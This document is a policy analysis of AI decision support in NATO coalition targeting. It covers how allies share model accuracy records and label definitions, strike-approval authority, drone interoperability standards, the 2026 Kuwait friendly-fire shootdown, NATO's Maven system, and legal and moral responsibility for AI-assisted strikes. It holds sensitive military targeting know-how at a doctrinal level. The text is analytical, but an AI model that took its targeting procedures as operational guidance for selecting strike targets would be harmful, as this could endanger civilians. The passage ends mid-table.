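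### What the operator needs to know about a model

Lynch wants allies to agree on how to document a model's training, how to attribute its outputs, and what level of confidence each use requires. For the operator in the example, that means at least the following:

| Information supplied with the output | What the operator can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The definition of each label | Whether two reports really disagree |
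| How often the model is right at the stated score, for this kind of object | How much weight the report deserves |
| The number of test cases and the mix of objects in them | How reliable the accuracy figure is, and whether it applies here |
| The source and date of the image, and the origin of the training data | Whether two models are likely to share a mistake |
| The version of the model that the testers used | Whether the record describes the model now in service |
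| A contact in the country that supplied the output | Whom to ask, and who can correct it |

Testing a model on only a few cases leaves its accuracy uncertain. If model B was right in 12 of 20 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which barely rules out the claimed 80%. With 120 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%.

An operator with seven minutes for a nomination can't read a technical file. The display should show B's "80%" with a note that such outputs have been right 60% of the time. The rest of the file can stay one click away.

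Countries may be reluctant to supply even this much, because a record of where a model fails would be very useful to an enemy. Lynch also points out that allied intelligence must pass through 32 national classification systems. A country could share the accuracy figures while keeping its training images secret. Alternatively, a NATO body could test every member's model on the same hidden set of images, which would also make the figures comparable.

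Allies would still have to decide what a given confidence level allows an operator to do. A 30% chance that a vehicle is hostile may be enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look. If one country requires 60% for that and another requires 20%, their operators will treat the same track differently, and each will believe they have followed the rules.

### Who may approve a strike, and who may object

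Deni and colleagues warn that if allies have different expectations about who can authorise a strike, a headquarters could block one that should go ahead or allow one that should not. Suppose a colonel in a multinational headquarters approves a target, but the government that owns the nearest aircraft requires a general to approve such targets. The screen would show "approved" even though the crew still needed a general's approval. The operator who passes on the order needs to know which countries' forces the approval covers.

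Allies can disagree even about what counts as a target. NATO's targeting doctrine, in a later edition than the one that carries Italy's reservation, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create certain effects. This definition could cover a group that staff only want to influence with messages. The United States defines the term more narrowly and reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO targeting. An American officer and a Danish one could therefore disagree about whether an entry belongs on the target list before discussing the evidence for it.

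Countries also restrict what they share. Posey and Stenzel (2024), in *Technology and Trust*, note that national caveats, the limits a member state puts on its contribution, keep some information from allies. They expect a shared cloud to let some data flow freely and hold other data behind "gates". An operator might then receive the label "hostile" without the radio intercept that justified it. The display should at least show that a country is withholding evidence. Otherwise the operator may think that no evidence exists, or assume that someone else has checked it.

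An operator who doubts an output has to be able to object. On the *Gettysburg*, people failed to challenge a mistake forcefully enough even though they served in the same navy and spoke the same language. A junior officer in a foreign headquarters has more reasons to stay silent, such as weaker English or a national custom of not contradicting a superior. That officer needs to know whom to call, whether the nomination stops while the other country investigates, and what to do if nobody answers. Liaison officers, whom a force posts to an ally's headquarters, can help a good deal because they know both sides' habits.

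Posey and Stenzel argue that trust comes mainly from serving and training together. They are probably right that it is easier to call a colleague from last year's exercise than to call a stranger. But trust can lead an operator to accept a colleague's output without checking it. Joint training is more useful if participants practise rejecting one another's outputs as well as passing them on.

European forces may soon need more people who know these limits. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends delegating more authority so that forces can strike faster. Its *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* also calls on allies to align their targeting policies and procedures, partly so that two countries don't both strike the same target. The two recommendations depend on each other because a captain who has just received authority to approve strikes may have nobody to ask what an ally permits,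 while a general with a legal staff can look it up.

### Shared control of a drone

NATO already has a detailed standard that lets one country's control station work with another's drone. NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4586 defines how control stations, drones and command systems exchange data. A NATO draft of its third edition sets out five levels of interoperability.

| Level | What the other country's operator can do |
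|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's sensor data indirectly, for example through a headquarters |
| 2 | Receive the sensor data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the drone itself, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

A Spanish patrol with level 2 access to a Dutch drone could watch its video. With level 3 access, the patrol could turn the camera towards a road it was about to use. The draft treats control of the payload and the aircraft as independent, so the Dutch operator could keep flying the drone while the Spanish operator aimed the camera. The two would have to agree what to do when the aircraft must turn to bring the road into the camera's view.

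The levels describe a technical ability, and the countries involved decide whether to permit its use. In the draft, "payload" includes weapons, and the standard contains messages for operating them. Level 3 could therefore enable a foreign operator to release a weapon, but it doesn't determine who may approve the strike. The draft also defines a handover technically, as passing control of a drone or payload from one control station to another. It doesn't specify what the outgoing operator should tell the incoming one, which was the weak point when the watch changed on the *Gettysburg*.

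The current edition, NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), acknowledges these gaps in its scope, stating that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability". Levels 3 to 5 assume that the countries already have a plan for letting another unit operate the drone, but the standard does not provide that plan or address how skilled the operators must be. The levels are also slightly ambiguous, because level 5 covers only launch and recovery in the draft, whereas NATO's *Implementation Guidelines for AEP-84* (2017) describe it as including everything in level 4. Countries that agree to level 5 should therefore check that they are using the same definition.

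The standard applies to aircraft. *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems*, a paper from an EU-funded project, found no approved STANAG for controlling unmanned systems across air, land and sea.

### Training standards for drone operators

A separate agreement, STANAG 4670, covers the operators' skills. A standards catalogue lists the agreement, NATO's *Minimum Training Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operators and Pilots* (2019), as current. Its training text is ATP-3.3.8.1. A superseded edition of that text, NATO's *ATP-3.3.8.1* (2019), has one annex for a basic qualification and another for missions with other services and countries. The division makes sense because a skilled drone operator may not know how an ally requests a strike.

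Haider (2024), in *Introducing NATO's New UAS Training Methodology*, describes a revision meant to replace a "patchwork" of national training. It assigns each operation to one of three categories according to its risk:

- **Open:** small drones that stay within the operator's sight, usually below 400 feet.
- **Specific:** more complex flights, such as those beyond the operator's sight. A drone that can release a payload heavier than one kilogram belongs at least here.
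- **Certified:** large, long-range drones whose pilots need training comparable to that for a crewed aircraft.

The score for each operation depends on the drone's weight and weapons, the airspace, and whether the operator can see the drone. Haider expected final approval in 2025.

This would give allies good reason to trust one another's flying. Haider's account of the syllabus covers weather, air law, navigation, emergencies and, at the highest level, target tracking and weapons, but not how to judge an AI model's output. A pilot certified for the most demanding missions might therefore have no training in what a confidence score from an ally's AI model means.

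Haider also explains that NATO and the EU use "operator" differently. NATO means the person controlling the drone, while the EU means the organisation that owns or rents it. A rule that "the operator must approve each release" would apply to a sergeant under NATO's definition and possibly to a ministry under the EU's.

### How forces measure interoperability

The US Army has a tool called the Army Interoperability Measurement System (AIMS). Trained observers at an exercise answer multiple-choice questions about areas such as command, intelligence and fires, and add notes. A spreadsheet turns the answers into a score for each area. Army analysts then look for weaknesses and recommend improvements to the countries that took part.

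The British Army built a similar tool, the Multinational Interoperability Assessment Tool (MIAT), which units could use to assess themselves or a partner. Both tools grew out of a list of questions from a joint programme of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand armies. The British Army tested MIAT but stopped developing it for lack of resources.

Deni and colleagues consider AIMS the most promising tool for NATO but find serious problems with it. Most of its questions are about equipment. On many, a technical solution gets the highest mark, and a solution people work out between themselves gets a lower one. Liaison officers count in a unit's favour on some questions and against it on most others. The tool also averages answers that don't share a scale, such as yes/no answers and levels from 0 to 3.

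An average score can hide the most important fault. Suppose an assessment has ten questions, each scored from 0 to 3, and a force scores 3 on the eight about equipment but 0 on the two about whether operators can challenge an ally's nomination. Its average is 2.4, comfortably above NATO's "compatible" level, although nobody in the force can stop a bad nomination. Deni and colleagues recommend showing how the scores are distributed instead of relying on a single total.

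The human part gets the least attention mainly because it is hard to measure. Observers can easily check whether a data link carries a message, but they may disagree about whether two officers trust each other, and AIMS training spends little time on making observers' judgements consistent. Results also change with the people involved. Countries typically rotate their crews on NATO's Baltic air-policing mission every four months, so a good result in spring may describe people who have left by autumn.

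Pride and politics make command relationships harder to assess. Deni and colleagues note that commanders sometimes have trouble accepting such assessments, and that people may behave differently when they know they are being watched. A finding that a country's officers don't listen to foreign subordinates is also more embarrassing than a poor technical score, which the country can blame on old radios.

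NATO tests its systems each year at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX) in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO's Military Power* (2026) describes how operators and engineers from many countries connect their command systems there, find out what fails and fix it. Posey and Stenzel add that CWIX tests systems against the requirements of Federated Mission Networking, a framework that lets each country keep its own network while meeting a common standard. They say the exercise concentrates on human as well as technical interoperability.

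CWIX can show that a Polish headquarters receives a Canadian track correctly, and it lets the two countries' operators meet. To test whether the operators can disagree, the organisers could put a wrong nomination into one country's data, then record whether an operator from another country objected and how long the objection took to reach someone who could act on it.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

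The war in Iran produced a serious failure of identification between partners. At about 7 am local time on 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait is not a NATO member but hosts American forces. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released that day, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

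It is less clear who fired. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer considered ground fire the leading theory. Central Command declined to comment on this. A former US Air Force pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind, but this is an inference from the outcome.

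It is also not known whether the American jets had IFF switched on. The former pilot called the shootdown "perplexing", because pilots learn to query an aircraft's transponder and, if they get no friendly reply, to identify it by sight. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. That attack may have contributed to a hasty decision, but nobody has shown that it did.

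The official description has changed little since. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, list the three jets as lost to friendly fire. Abraham's *Iran war* still called the incident an apparent case of friendly fire in December.

The established facts show that a partner's forces attacked three friendly aircraft, but not which check failed. None of these accounts mentions an AI model. A useful investigation would establish whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned route, whether anyone sent an IFF query and what came back, who gave permission to fire, and how much time passed between the shots. If the first and last shots were a minute apart, an American controller with a direct line to the Kuwaiti crew might have saved two of the jets, but if they were seconds apart,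 the countries could have prevented the losses only by sharing better information beforehand.

### NATO's own version of Maven

Many of these problems could arise on a platform NATO now has, the Maven Smart System. NATO's operational headquarters, Allied Command Operations, chose the system for military planning in April 2025 and said it would start using it within 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. It is also cleared to run on NATO's classified network.

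NATO Maven can run models from several countries, including those of the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta. This is convenient and could put Lynch's two contradictory reports on one screen. But agreement between models could be misleading, for example if two of them read the same outdated record.

Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, describes a partial remedy in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*. Maven keeps a lineage, or provenance record, for each piece of data, including which application processed it. It also gives NATO's systems common definitions, so that "jet" refers to the same kind of object in each. The lineage record is a clear improvement on the older draft drone standard, which defined fusion as blending information from several sources and added that "the origin of the initial individual items should then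 no longer be apparent". An operator following that definition could not have discovered that two reports came from the same image.

An operator can see from a label's lineage that model B produced it this morning from yesterday's image. The lineage won't show how often B is right, which might be only 60% of the time, unless someone has measured that and attached the result.

NATO's public descriptions of operator roles remain general. David says that AI acts as a "Digital Staff Officer" that offers several "pre-vetted" courses of action but doesn't make the decision. A human stays in the loop for lethal engagements. This establishes that a person decides, but not who that person is, which country they come from, how much time they have, or what happens when an officer from another country objects. The term "pre-vetted" also needs explaining, because a commander who chooses among three options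 has no say over those that the system or its users have already discarded.

The human role is clearer in NATO's exercises, where the stakes are lower. Maven drafts a storyline, and planners, who have the authority to change it, then edit, refine and reuse it. According to Allied Command Transformation, the tool speeds up the work while people keep ownership of the exercise design. An equally clear description of the human role in target nominations would be more valuable.

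By late November 2026 everyone in Allied Command Operations could use Maven, and NATO planned to extend it to the rest of the organisation. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, David says that senior commanders support Maven but that many mid-level officers would rather "stick with the PowerPoint", an attitude he calls dangerous. Some of these officers are no doubt just attached to their habits, but mid-level staff also do much of the checking, and some may have noticed faults that generals haven't. Before trying to persuade them to use Maven, the task force should find out which outputs they distrust and whether that distrust is justified.

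### Common rules or national discretion

Lynch and David disagree, at least in emphasis, about what NATO should do first. Lynch thinks the alliance's progress depends mainly on governance, meaning common standards for data and model documentation, and expects the outcome to be decided within three years. David says that NATO and Europe tend to over-regulate, and that his team tests systems without waiting for a signed STANAG. He argues that a successful trial creates demand for a standard, and that a platform everyone uses becomes one in practice.

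David's approach suits questions that a trial can answer, such as whether two systems exchange data. NATO's formal process is slow (Posey and Stenzel count 1,149 standardisation agreements on its website), but a trial can't determine how confident a model must be before an ally acts on its output, or whose approval counts. If a platform spreads before members have settled those matters, they will be left with its default settings, which few of them will have chosen.

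NATO's Next Generation Targeting project makes this more urgent. According to Allied Command Transformation, the project will connect national systems and reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. It will also feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and legal thresholds into the automated targeting system, which should reduce the staff's workload, while human judgement remains "the ultimate authority". Trials were planned for CWIX in June 2026 and two further events in the autumn.

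In a coalition, those thresholds have to vary by country. If one member forbids strikes on a certain kind of bridge and another allows them, the list needs to show which forces may attack it. The other members would probably refuse to adopt the strictest country's rules, even though that would be simple, and adopting the loosest rules would put some operators in breach of their national orders.

Governments have strong reasons to decide for themselves whether to approve force, because they send their own troops and differ about ethics and about how serious a threat is. But if one country's lawyer advises against a strike, the headquarters may be able to give the target to another country's aircraft, in which case the first country's caution protects nobody. Allies could reduce this risk by requiring that a refusal and its reasons stay attached to the target nomination.

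Countries have much less reason to insist on discretion over how they describe what a model produces. No country gives up control over its forces by explaining what its labels mean or how often its scores are right. Deni and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for measuring interoperability, with a common data format that each country can use with its own tools. The same approach to AI would let members keep their own models and rules for approving strikes, as long as allied operators could see both.

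Getting members to comply would be difficult. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that the alliance has no mechanism for enforcing AI standards. The GLOBSEC US Foundation warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO, which wants interoperability, and the EU, which wants more control over its own technology. But NATO decides which models connect to its own version of Maven. It could require an accuracy record, label definitions and a national contact before connecting a model, which would give members that want allies to use their models a reason to meet these requirements.

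## Who answers for the outcome

The record of a nomination can include an ally's refusal and the names of the people who approved the nomination. But those names cover only the last few decisions behind a strike. Suppose the truck under the trees was carrying water, and the strike killed its driver and two bystanders. An operator nominated the truck and a commander approved the attack. Before that, a company had trained the model that labelled the truck a launcher, a ministry had bought the model, a technical team had connected it to the operator's display, and an ally had supplied the image.

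The people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks cannot pass the blame to the model. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, addresses them, not machines, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*.

| Who | What they control | What they can know | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Accepting, rejecting or questioning an output; sometimes stopping an attack | What the display and other sources show | Check the target, if they have a say in the attack |
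| Commander | Approval, weapon, timing, and the time staff get for review | Staff findings and reported faults | Take precautions; prevent and punish subordinates' crimes |
| Integrator | Links between model, databases and displays; default settings | How the parts behave together | Mostly contracts and service regulations |
| Developer | Training data, model design, early tests | Test results and known failures | Mostly contracts and national law |
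| Procuring ministry | What to buy and which tests to demand | Test results and what the supplier discloses | Carry out the state's legal review of new weapons |
| State | Everything its armed forces and officials do | Whatever they know between them | Obey humanitarian law and repair the harm from breaches |
| Allied state | The data, models and weapons it supplies | What its partner and public reports tell it | Not knowingly help a partner break the law |

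The developer probably knows most about how the model fails but has few duties under the law of war. The operator may have a legal duty to check the truck while knowing nothing about the model except the score it gives.

### The duty to check a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take every practicable step to check that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the rule is also customary law, which binds countries outside the treaty.

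It is less clear whether the rule applies to an operator. When governments negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria thought it could realistically bind only senior commanders. Sari prefers the British military manual, which extends the rule to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative". Under the manual, the rule applies to anyone who has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. That probably includes an operator who can drop a nomination, but probably not one who must forward every output above a set score. In the latter case, more of the responsibility falls on whoever set the score.

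Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object under attack is the one the information describes. In the water truck case, the lawyer did nothing wrong, because a missile launcher is a lawful target. The mistake was in assessing the label's reliability, which the operator and the staff may each have assumed the other had checked.

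The duty is one of effort, so a strike on the wrong object does not by itself prove a breach. If a drone could have photographed the truck again in ten minutes and the truck showed no sign of moving, failing to request another photograph was probably a breach. If the truck had seemed about to fire, the answer might be different. A commander who sends four reviewers 300 nominations in a shift should not be able to use their lack of time as a defence, because the commander caused it.

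Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires that this be more likely than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than "mere speculation". The vehicle in the earlier example, with a 73% chance of being hostile, would meet the Norwegian standard but probably not the French one. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, since the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a misidentification.

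Autonomous weapons make it harder to say when a target must be verified. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object a force attacks. Even if launchers are lawful targets, the vehicle a sensor has just found must still be identified as a launcher rather than a lorry. An operator therefore cannot complete the check when activating a weapon that will choose its own target. Sari reads the International Committee of the Red Cross as wanting the operator to complete it before launch. If the duty applies to the particular object and must be met before launch, a force could not lawfully send such a weapon after targets nobody has seen. Sari instead divides the check between people and the weapon, which would let the weapon decide whether an object matches the intended type of target. The people who planned the attack would presumably still answer for their judgement that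 it could do so reliably.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

A breach of the duty to verify is not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, the attacker must have meant to direct the attack at them. An operator who honestly mistook the water truck for a launcher did not mean to attack civilians, even if they checked carelessly. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in some cases of this kind, but the Rome Statute's wording is harder to read that way.

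The result would be the same if a human analyst had mislabelled the truck. Much of the difficulty that writers attribute to AI therefore predates AI.

Under the Rome Statute's doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The commander is liable only if a subordinate committed a crime. An operator's honest mistake may not be a crime, and a model cannot fill the subordinate's place because it cannot form criminal intent. Additional Protocol I is somewhat broader because it covers subordinates' breaches of the treaty and mentions disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility.

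The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because they are not subordinates, but also calls it a key mechanism for punishing commanders who deploy systems with foreseeable, serious defects. These claims are compatible only if the second concerns the commander's own decision to use the weapon. Sending a weapon that cannot tell lorries from launchers into a crowded town may be an unlawful attack in itself, and a prosecutor would not need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

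*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds the problem of delay. A commander authorises the system some time before it attacks, and can later deny knowing what it would do. The paper concludes that command responsibility makes the accountability deficit worse. This seems to underestimate what a commander knows. Someone who activates a weapon over a valley for six hours doesn't know which vehicle it will hit, but does know which types it will accept as targets, whether civilians use the valley road, and what testers reported about the weapon's mistakes.

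National military law can punish negligence as well as intent. The US Navy's charges after the *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker did not require anyone to have intended the collision. American military law is also more likely than the ICC to lead to a trial over a strike such as the one on Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

### Suppliers, ministries and integrators

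A developer who sells a faulty model is very unlikely to be a war criminal. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A company that wants its model to find launchers has no such purpose when the model mislabels a water truck as one.

Civil claims face obstacles too. In the United States, a supplier generally escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The Supreme Court set out this defence in 1988, in a case about a military helicopter. The defence gives the supplier a reason to disclose known failures, after which the ministry has more to explain.

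A developer can also refuse some uses, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it declined to let the US military use its language models for fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) objects that this refusal implies that a person's authorisation is the main safeguard, which may not be enough. The objection is fair for decision support, where the same model could still have labelled the truck.

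Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ministry is usually well placed to organise this review. Autonomous weapons clearly need one, but it is less clear whether a system that only recommends targets does, even though it may influence far more strikes. The German research institute GIGA argues that reviews before deployment are meaningless for systems that evolve unpredictably in use. A ministry could partly address this objection by freezing each version of the model and repeating the review after any substantial update.

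Integrators get the least attention. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) define them as the people who fit AI into existing systems and organisations and translate between developers and users. They write that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", and both descriptions leave out the integrator. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but its argument also applies to targeting.

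In one example, from 1942, Müller and colleagues show how poor practice can defeat a sound cipher. American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese codeword "AF" stood for Midway, an island in the Pacific. They broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Nobody had taught the Japanese users to change their location codewords.

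Something similar may have happened at Minab, where an analyst reportedly flagged the change to the school in a tool that had no link to the target database. Each program may have worked as its developer intended, but the missing link was an integration fault. If a force names the person responsible for such links, an investigator can ask that person why this one was missing. However, naming someone is unfair if they had no authority to make the database's owner accept a connection.

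### The state and its allies

A state can be responsible even when no individual has committed a crime. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) sets out the rules, which the International Law Commission, a UN body, adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so what they do with AI is attributable to it.

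The Lieber Institute thinks attribution becomes difficult when a system acts unpredictably, without specific human direction. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues more convincingly that attribution in such cases depends on who acted, not on how closely they controlled the result. An army unit's decision to use the system is attributable to the state because the army is a state organ. Proving a breach is harder because it requires showing which feasible check the force left out. Victims also face state immunity and classified evidence.

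Other states can act on their behalf. Zigane explains that any state may invoke a breach of the basic rules of humanitarian law, because those rules protect interests that all countries share. Any state may also take lawful measures to end the breach, such as suspending weapons exports or cutting off access to military AI. States seldom do so because of alliances and trade.

An ally that helps with an unlawful act is responsible under stricter conditions. It must know the circumstances that make its partner's act unlawful, it must intend its help to facilitate that act, and the help must actually do so. The act must also be one that would be unlawful if the ally did it. The country that supplied the satellite image of the truck in good faith did not have that knowledge, so it is not responsible under this rule. If investigators then told it that its partner had struck 20 civilian lorries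 using the same feed, and it kept sending images, it would have a much weaker case for denying responsibility.

Zigane concludes that American aid to Israel meets all these conditions, citing official reports of Israeli violations that US officials could read. The argument about knowledge is the strongest. The argument about purpose is more disputable, because a government can want an ally's operations to succeed without wanting it to carry out unlawful strikes.

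These rules complicate cooperation between allies. Allied operators need to know how often one another's models are wrong, but a government that shares its models' error records also creates evidence of what both sides knew. Some legal departments will probably advise against sharing them.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites when discussing AI decision support. Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they understand it well enough to predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so eventually neither its maker nor its user meets that condition.

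Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow reasoned that a just war requires somebody who can be held responsible for each death, and that nobody fairly can be when the weapon makes the choice. The programmer may have warned the army of the weapon's limits, the commander could not control its choice, and punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. GIGA has recently argued likewise that no single actor understands or controls the system well enough to bear legal blame.

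The argument is strongest for systems that learn during use. If developers freeze a model before release, testers can estimate how often it makes mistakes, even though nobody may be able to predict the next one. A commander who knows that one label in twenty is wrong and orders strikes on the labels alone has accepted that risk for other people, and can be blamed for it even if nobody could have predicted which label would be wrong.

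The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises these as having nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the reasons morally, nobody who can explain them publicly, and nobody in a position to prevent the harm. Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the general resigns over the water truck, someone has taken the blame, but the driver's family still doesn't know why the model selected him, and the next operator, who has the same display, may be no better able to prevent similar harm.

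Accountability gaps also occur without AI. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone for the Kabul drone strike that killed ten civilians. Its spokesman blamed a breakdown in process, not negligence or misconduct.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

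The *John S. McCain* case fits this description well, because the Navy charged sailors while the designers of the steering system faced no known consequences. The captain of the *Gettysburg* fits it only partly. His equipment was faulty, but he could have called the carrier to ask which jets were still in the air.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects its use. An operator with half a second to veto a shot cannot deliberate, and one who sees an ally's false "80%" cannot foresee much. Blaming either operator for the outcome is questionable, and an investigator should ask who left them in that position.

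The definition doesn't excuse everyone. The Israeli officer who reported spending 20 seconds on each target apparently had time to look longer. If policy discouraged that, the commanders who made the policy deserve most of the blame, but the officer may deserve some too.

### Answering through command or across the system's life

Militaries can already avoid a gap in responsibility by making commanders answer for whatever happens under their command. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that people who focus on an operator's direct control misunderstand how armed forces assign responsibility. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, places AI in a long line of weapons, from artillery to strategic bombing, that put distance between those who use force and those it harms. It denies that AI fundamentally changes the moral structure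 that governs force.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function. Nobody can transfer that accountability to a technology, and officers must document every delegation.

A person can take responsibility in this way without having been at fault. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, where Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed him to the same conclusion. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. This partially answers Sparrow, because people can reasonably accept responsibility for decisions whose results they could not foresee.

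Holding the commanding officer responsible works less well if the officer cannot find out how the system fails. Ramos knew his snipers and could question them. If a colonel signs for a model whose test results the supplier keeps secret, the public learns who is responsible but little else. The colonel can then become the moral crumple zone in place of someone more junior.

The alternative is to spread responsibility over the system's life. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist based in Denmark who led the AutoPractices Project, argues that decisions emerge from the interaction of people and machines. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) says a person added at the end may therefore be merely "ornamental", a term borrowed from legal scholars. The project, which drew on 49 contributors, divides a system's life into nine stages, from the decisions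 before development to review and retirement. In Geneva in June, Bode (2026) called for channels through which operators can challenge a system's outputs and report problems to the people responsible for earlier stages.

For the water truck, this would mean that the operator's complaint about poor launcher labels reached the developer before the strike, which the command reply alone does not ensure. The weakness is that when seven parties share responsibility, each can blame the other six. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests a matrix that links specific actions to interface engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. Such a matrix is most convincing if one commander still answers for the whole, because the public then knows whom to ask and the commander can use the matrix to find out what went wrong.

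### Control by design or at the point of use

Two recent accounts both treat the operator as a weak last safeguard but differ on what the operator should still do. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*. In the series, developers choose the data and the interface, and commanders limit the area, the targets and the duration. Operators guide the weapon by authorising adjustments, observe it, and end an engagement that risks breaking the law. They may have the least control of anyone, but the series still treats them as the final safeguard.

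Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that most control should be built into the system's design. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may carry explosives. Any rule for white vans must balance missed threats against attacks on innocent drivers. Santoro argues that this balance is a matter of policy and that a tired soldier should not have to decide it again for each van. In his view, operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, but should not be the main check on individual decisions.

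Santoro is right about the balance. If a commander accepts that 2% of engagements may hit the wrong object, 1,000 engagements will produce about 20 such mistakes. Writing down the 2% figure makes the commander answerable for it, whereas nobody chooses the error rate that results from leaving the matter to operators.

The case against overriding individual decisions is weaker, because it assumes that the operator is under extreme time pressure and has no more information than the system. The *Vincennes* incident supports Santoro, since the crew misread good data. But on the *Gettysburg*'s network, someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and a model working from the tracks would not have had that information. The power to stop a single shot is worth keeping where an operator has a source that the system lacks.

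Santoro also argues that if a situation is too new for a model, a stressed human will probably do no better. That may be true of recognising the van, but the human can wait or ask someone. Designers can build a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. This is perhaps the best version of Santoro's proposal, but someone must then be available to answer instead.

More control at the design stage means engineers make more of the legally important choices. Just Security warns that without lawyers in the early work, technical choices will determine compliance. Santoro would extend the military's distinction between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known failure would then bear more responsibility than one who followed sound procedures. This is sensible, but military law rarely binds a civilian engineer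 at a software company, so governments would need to write such duties into contracts or legislation.

### What an investigator needs on record

Investigators can apply these distinctions only if they know what the operator saw. Two imaginary logs of the water truck show how much that knowledge depends on the detail recorded.

| Time | Bare log | Full log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | (no entry) | Screen shows "launcher, 86%"; the image is 52 minutes old, but its age appears only in a submenu |
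| 10:02:40 | (no entry) | Operator asks for a new image |
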